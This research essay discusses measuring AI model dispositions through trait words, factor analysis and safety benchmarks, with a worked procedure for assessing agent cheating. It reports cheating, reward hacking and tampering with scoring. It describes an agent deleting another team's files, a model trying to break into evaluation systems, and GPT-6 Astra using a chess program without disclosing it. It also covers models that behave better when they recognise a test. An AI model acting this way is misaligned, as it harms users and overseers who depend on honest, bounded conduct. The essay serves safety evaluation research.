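People use trait words with models for different purposes, and a word that works for one may fail for another.

To instruct a model, a developer needs a word that the model represents and can act on. Human trait words work well for this, as the effect of prompts on questionnaire scores already suggested. But traits do not always combine. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes work that adds and subtracts persona vectors for both ends of each Big Five dimension. When Zeng and colleagues added two vectors at once to Qwen3-8B, both traits remained strong in only 64 of 171 pairs. One trait suppressed the other in 67 pairs, and both weakened in 40. "Angry" and "evil" weakened each other, although a person can easily be both.

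The effect of an instruction also depends on when the model receives it. Models trained on insecure code no longer become broadly misaligned if the user in the training prompts explicitly asks for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that writing bad code on request suggests an obedient character, while writing it unasked suggests a malicious one. In this case, reasoning about human character helps developers design training data.

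A trait word describes a model well to users only if it creates the right expectations, because users will fill in the rest from their experience of other people. A customer who is told that a model is conscientious may expect it to keep its promises and check its work. That would be a reasonable inference about a person, but a vector for conscientiousness doesn't support it for a model, because the vector shows only how the model behaves when told to be conscientious. A description such as "often reassures people before asking questions" is longer but leaves users less to guess.

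Prediction is the most demanding use of human trait words. So far they have done best at predicting changes within a model, such as the spread of bad conduct after narrow training, and less well at predicting differences between models. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) trained 11 versions of Llama-3-8B on different kinds of text, gave them a Big Five questionnaire and compared the scores with exam results. They report that versions with weaker social traits reasoned better. However, the trait scores were self-reports, and with about a dozen models a correlation has to reach nearly 0.6 to be statistically significant. The versions' names did not predict ability either. The "Health Advisor" did worse on health questions than the original model and eight of the other ten versions.

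A trait word can also describe the character correctly but fail to describe the model, if something other than the character determines the answer. Marks and colleagues don't know how often this happens, but they give a hypothetical example. A model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. If it switches, both characters are honest, but the user still gets a misleading answer.

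## How should dimensions be chosen when the purpose is safety?

A company that wants to give an AI agent access to its servers needs to know what harm the agent might do in situations nobody has tested yet. This aim can favour different dimensions from the aim of summarising how models differ. For example, models vary a great deal in how much they use full sentences, but this rarely hurts anyone, while deleting another team's files may matter far more even if every model rarely does it.

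For safety, a dimension is useful if a model's score on it predicts harmful conduct in situations not used to produce the score. For example, Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the claim that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about settings where more is at stake. Researchers can test this claim, and the result does not depend on how much of the variation between models a cheating score explains.

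### What a factor analysis leaves out

Dispositions that all models share cannot form a factor, and researchers often remove the items that would show them before the analysis starts. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from up to 192 models to 5,255 items in eight safety benchmarks. They dropped 188 items that had no valid answers or that every model had answered alike. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, left out 27 of their 904 test scenarios because all 24 models scored the same on each.

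Factor analysis drops tests that every model fails, as well as tests that every model passes, because the scores don't vary. If every agent on the market falsified its results in 20 per cent of the tasks it could not solve, buyers would urgently need to know, but no factor would reflect it.

Rare behaviours are a separate problem. If a behaviour occurs with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs, this gives:

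| Number of runs | Chance of seeing the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 30 (the most Zhao and colleagues kept for one model, task and harness) | 0.3% |
| 348 (their average for one model) | 3.4% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

A service that handles a million tasks a day would meanwhile produce the behaviour about 100 times a day.

Methods that shorten tests can make this worse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen items can estimate a model's score on some safety benchmarks, which cuts the cost of testing by 97 to 99 per cent. They choose items by their information, *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the model's chance of passing the item and *a* is how sharply the item separates models. With *a* = 2, an item that a model passes half the time has an information value of 1, while an item that it fails once in 10,000 attempts has a value of about 0.0004. A short test built this way ranks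 models efficiently, but it will leave out items that models rarely fail, even if a failure would be disastrous.

Behaviours that are rare overall are easier to find by testing situations in which they are more common. Suppose one task in 1,000 is impossible, and an agent cheats on 10 per cent of impossible tasks and on no others. It then cheats once in 10,000 runs on average. Thirty runs on tasks chosen at random would almost certainly show no cheating, but 30 runs on impossible tasks have a 96 per cent chance of showing at least one case.

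The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) came across such a situation by accident. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

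*PropensityBench* (2025) creates similar situations deliberately. An agent has a permitted tool and a forbidden one that would also complete the task. The permitted tool always returns an error, so the agent must either keep trying it or use the forbidden one, while messages put the agent under pressure. *Propensity Inference* (2026) found that threats to the AI and conflicts between goals made unsanctioned behaviour more frequent. Tests like these show when a model misbehaves. To estimate how often it will misbehave in use, researchers also need to know how often those situations arise, which is much harder to find out.

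### Lists of harmful behaviours

Safety researchers mostly start from named harmful behaviours, such as sycophancy, deception, cheating and sabotage, rather than from factors. Petrova and Burden list 37 such behaviours in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness to attack, corrigibility (accepting human correction and shutdown) and scheming. They drew these from recorded incidents, attempts to break deployed systems, the research literature and system cards (developers' reports on their own models). They wrote some of the test scenarios themselves and produced others with the automated tools Bloom, which turns a description of a behaviour into scenarios, and Petri, which probes a model for worrying conduct.

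Some lists are very specific. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", a much narrower subject than dishonesty in general.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, covers 17 benchmarks, including sycophancy and "dark patterns". Its cheating test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary to reach a goal. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared store of files and deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using. A Ukrainian news site, in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives some of the results below:

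| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These differences are large enough to guide a choice between models. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, so the developer matters, but the cheating rates of Google's three models in the table range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent.

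A ready-made list can still miss behaviors that nobody thought to include. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported publicly and uses a language model to sort them into categories. The largest named category is overeagerness, with 1,566 reports, compared with 328 for sycophancy and 217 for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Nobody has verified the reports, and they cover only what users notice. Sycophancy may be more common than it appears, because people are less likely to complain about a model that agrees with them.

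### Do harmful behaviours go together?

If a model that cheats is also likely to deceive and manipulate, evaluators could use one broad score to predict behaviours that nobody has tested. Petrova and Burden report the strongest evidence for a general trait of this kind. Across their 24 models, scores on the 37 behaviours had an average correlation of 0.54, and the first principal component explained 60.2 per cent of the variation. They compare this component to the general factor of human intelligence.

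Part of this general factor is capability. It correlated at 0.72 with an index of how capable the models are. A rough calculation shows how much that matters. If the general factor alone produced the average correlation of 0.54, a typical behaviour would correlate with it at √0.54 = 0.73, and with capability at 0.73 × 0.72 = 0.53. The correlation between two behaviours among equally capable models would then be

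(0.54 − 0.53²) / (1 − 0.53²) ≈ 0.36.

That is still a substantial link, but differences between developers may explain much of it. A company that invests heavily in safety training will probably improve many behaviours at once, as Petrova and Burden acknowledge. One judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, also scored all the behaviours, so a bias towards some style of answer would raise every correlation. Its scores agreed well with people's on 50 scenarios (0.84), but the model and the people rarely agreed on which faults an answer contained (0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1).

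*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compares only OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, which removes differences between developers. Scores on its safety evaluations had an average correlation of 0.107, which is more than chance would produce (at most about 0.03) but far too little to predict one behaviour from another. The first component explained 28.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 15 to 21 per cent by chance. The evaluations also had more varied formats than Petrova and Burden's scenarios, which may partly explain why the results differ.

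A benchmark's scoring format has a surprisingly large influence on how it ranks models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often ranked the models differently. In a regression on a subset of the benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did (0.275 against 0.138). When scored for accuracy, the social bias benchmark BBQ agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests.

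The same problem may affect the three factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found in eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47 per cent of the variation between 134 models and fitted badly, while three explained 77 per cent. They named these refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. But the factors also match the scoring methods:

| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
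|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Other trained scoring programs |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A search for set phrases |

Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests, so it is odd that it falls under truthfulness, unless the scoring method explains it. Refusal strictness is the most convincing of the three dimensions. Models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones. Two of the refusal tests had correlations of -0.67 and -0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests. Sharing a judge would not by itself make these correlations negative. Desai and colleagues found the same trade-off in a larger set of benchmarks. A single safety score would hide this trade-off by adding the two kinds of results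 together.

Self-preservation also falls outside Petrova and Burden's general factor, so a good overall score is almost no guide to how a model responds to the threat of shutdown. The loading is -0.113, which is indistinguishable from zero with 24 models. Petrova and Burden take the loading to mean that better-behaved models preserve themselves less. But 5 stands for exemplary conduct on their scale, so a negative loading would mean that better-behaved models did slightly worse on the self-preservation scenarios.

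Training experiments give more support to a broad trait. In emergent misalignment, bad conduct spread from a narrow topic, and InternetUA reports that in August 2026 Anthropic found a similar spread from cheating in training to more serious misbehaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues got good conduct to spread by replacing 5 per cent of a model's training data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model did better than one trained for as long on ordinary data on 44 of 53 other safety and health evaluations. The improvement was significant on 30 of them, and the model did significantly worse on three. When the new data concerned only health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

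These results show that one change in training can move many behaviours together, but not that ordinary models which cheat more also deceive more, because training that rewards honesty is different from whatever makes two commercial models differ. Training can also move behaviours in opposite directions. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that methods which reduced reward hacking increased sycophancy, although the increase nearly vanished in instruction-tuned models.

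The evidence therefore favours separate scores for separate harmful behaviours. A general score may help decide which models to examine first, but a model that scores well still needs to be tested for sabotage.

### Models that recognise a test

All these scores come from tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in use. This matters most if models differ in how much they change. In an invented example:

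| | Cheating in obvious tests | Cheating in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 20% |
| Model B | 10% | 12% |

A buyer who relied on the tests would choose the worse model. Tests can also make a model seem more misaligned than it is. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) attributes some apparent misalignment to models' tendency to please researchers.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for signs of such behaviour in the pattern of a model's answers. They told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either throughout or only in some cases, such as when a trigger phrase appeared. A model that is cautious only in some cases may refuse requests that most models accept and accept requests that most models refuse, an unlikely combination. Using a statistic that measures this, the researchers detected at least 80 per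 cent of the selectively cautious models, while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of normal models.

A flag justifies a closer look at a model but doesn't prove that it is selectively cautious. If 5 models in 100 were selectively cautious, the method would catch about 4 of them and also flag 9 or 10 normal ones, so only about 30 per cent of the flagged models would actually be selectively cautious. Detecting a model that is equally cautious throughout requires comparing its results with earlier ones. The models in this experiment were following simple instructions, and a model that had learned to hide its conduct might keep its pattern of answers plausible.

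Models do not always behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026), the prompt said that GPT-6 Astra was taking an evaluation of its own chess ability. The model used a chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final answer.

A model may behave well in a test because it notices that it is being tested. Researchers can reduce this problem by making tests resemble real work and by comparing matched versions with and without obvious signs of a test. The model may still notice, so they also need records from actual use, where a model that behaves well only in tests will eventually behave differently.

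### A procedure, worked through for cheating

The following procedure combines methods from the animal studies with those for language models. Nobody has published all of it together.

| Step | Applied to cheating | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the unit and the population | Programming agents now on sale, each with its tools and standing instructions | Inference |
| 2. Sample situations | Vary the task, the rules, the pressure and the stakes | Published in part |
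| 3. Collect items | Draw on human, safety and behavioural sources | Published for animals; inference for cheating |
| 4. Cross raters with models | Have every rater score every agent, with names hidden | Inference from the ape studies |
| 5. Derive and replicate factors | Find out which kinds of cheating go together | Published method, not yet applied to cheating |
| 6. Predict | Forecast cheating in situations kept out of steps 3 to 5 | Inference |
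| 7. Repeat | Run the checks again for each generation of models | Published in part |

A company buys an agent with its tools and instructions, so the sensible unit of analysis here is the whole system. The sample should include systems from several developers, and the analysis must account for similarities between models from the same developer. A service can also change while keeping the same name. To detect this, researchers can ask a fixed set of questions again and compare the new answers with earlier ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call this check a response fingerprint.

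Test situations need clear rules, because AISI defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. GPT-6 Astra used the chess program in 20 out of 20 games, but in none of five games after Hoang added a file defining "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning. Zero out of five is still compatible with a true rate of up to 45 per cent. Some of what looked like cheating may have been a different reading of the instructions. AISI likewise found that models called their own cheating wrong less than half the time.

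Researchers should therefore vary clarity deliberately. They could test every combination of five yes-or-no features: whether the task is solvable, whether a rule explicitly forbids the shortcut, whether the shortcut is easy to find, whether there is a deadline, and whether the stakes are high. This gives 2⁵ = 32 kinds of situation. With 30 runs of each, testing one agent takes 960 runs and testing 20 agents takes 19,200, which is fewer than the 30,000 ordinary runs needed to find a single rare behaviour in one agent. Researchers should leave the 16 high-stakes situations out of the analysis until step 6.

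*Broader horizons for animal personality research* recommends choosing traits to suit the research question, which here is what improper things agents might do to complete a task. Research on cheating by students and employees could suggest behaviours such as copying answers or reporting work that was never done. AISI's tests add searching the internet for solutions, attacking computers outside the task and probing the evaluation software, while user reports add misusing passwords and tampering with tests. Zeng and colleagues similarly drew their 53 traits from clinical, personality, education and AI research. Researchers should also read some runs without a list of behaviours to look for, so that they can find ones no source mentions.

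Programs can record some cheating without any rater. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable shortcuts into command-line tasks and automatically records when an agent takes one. This works only for shortcuts that the researchers planted. For other cheating, people and judge models should score the same transcripts so that the analysis can remove differences between raters.

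Missed cases also matter, because AISI describes the cheating rates from its automated monitor as minimum estimates. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of crude cheating and 50 per cent of subtle cheating. It will flag 9 per cent of runs by an agent that cheats crudely in 10 per cent of them, but 8 per cent of runs by an agent that cheats subtly in 16 per cent, so the second agent will look better. Researchers should plant known examples of each kind of cheating and measure how many the monitor finds.

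Factor analysis only picks up differences between agents, so kinds of cheating that all agents share should be listed separately with their rates. The others can go into a factor analysis, repeated with each developer's agents left out in turn. Twenty agents are too few to analyse dozens of items, so it would be better to start with about five kinds of cheating. These may well not form one factor, since AISI found that different models cheat in very different ways. If agent A looks up answers in 10 per cent of runs and agent B attacks other computers in 5 per cent, a single cheating score makes A look worse, but a company about to give an agent access to its servers should worry more about B.

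**The prediction.** The high-stakes situations now provide a test of the claim that Cawley quotes. Researchers use each agent's low-stakes scores to forecast how often it will cheat when the stakes are high, and compare the forecast with a simpler one that gives every agent the same average rate:

| | Forecast from the agent's score | Same forecast for all | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4% | 14% | 2% |
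| Agent B | 12% | 14% | 10% |
| Agent C | 24% | 14% | 30% |

In this invented case, forecasts from the scores are off by 3.3 percentage points on average and the common forecast is off by 10.7, so the scores are useful. They should also predict better than capability alone, and a broad factor should predict better than the rate for the one kind of cheating that matters to the user. If the broad factor doesn't, the narrow rate is the better safety measure.

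Forecasting rates also captures the shared dispositions that factor analysis misses. If all three agents cheated in 14 per cent of high-stakes runs, no score could rank them, but a forecast of 14 per cent for each would be correct, and the company would know from it not to leave any of them unsupervised.

Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for models released before and after October 2024 and found similar patterns, so such results can hold for newer models. Individual tests stop being useful sooner. Petrova and Burden's models already averaged 4.65 out of 5 for refusing harmful content, which leaves little room to tell better models apart. For each generation, researchers should keep some old situations for comparison and add new ones based on recent incidents. They should then repeat the forecasts as well as the factor analysis, because a cheating factor might keep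 the same loadings for years after it stops predicting what agents do with a company's servers. Once it stops predicting that, it should no longer count as a safety dimension.
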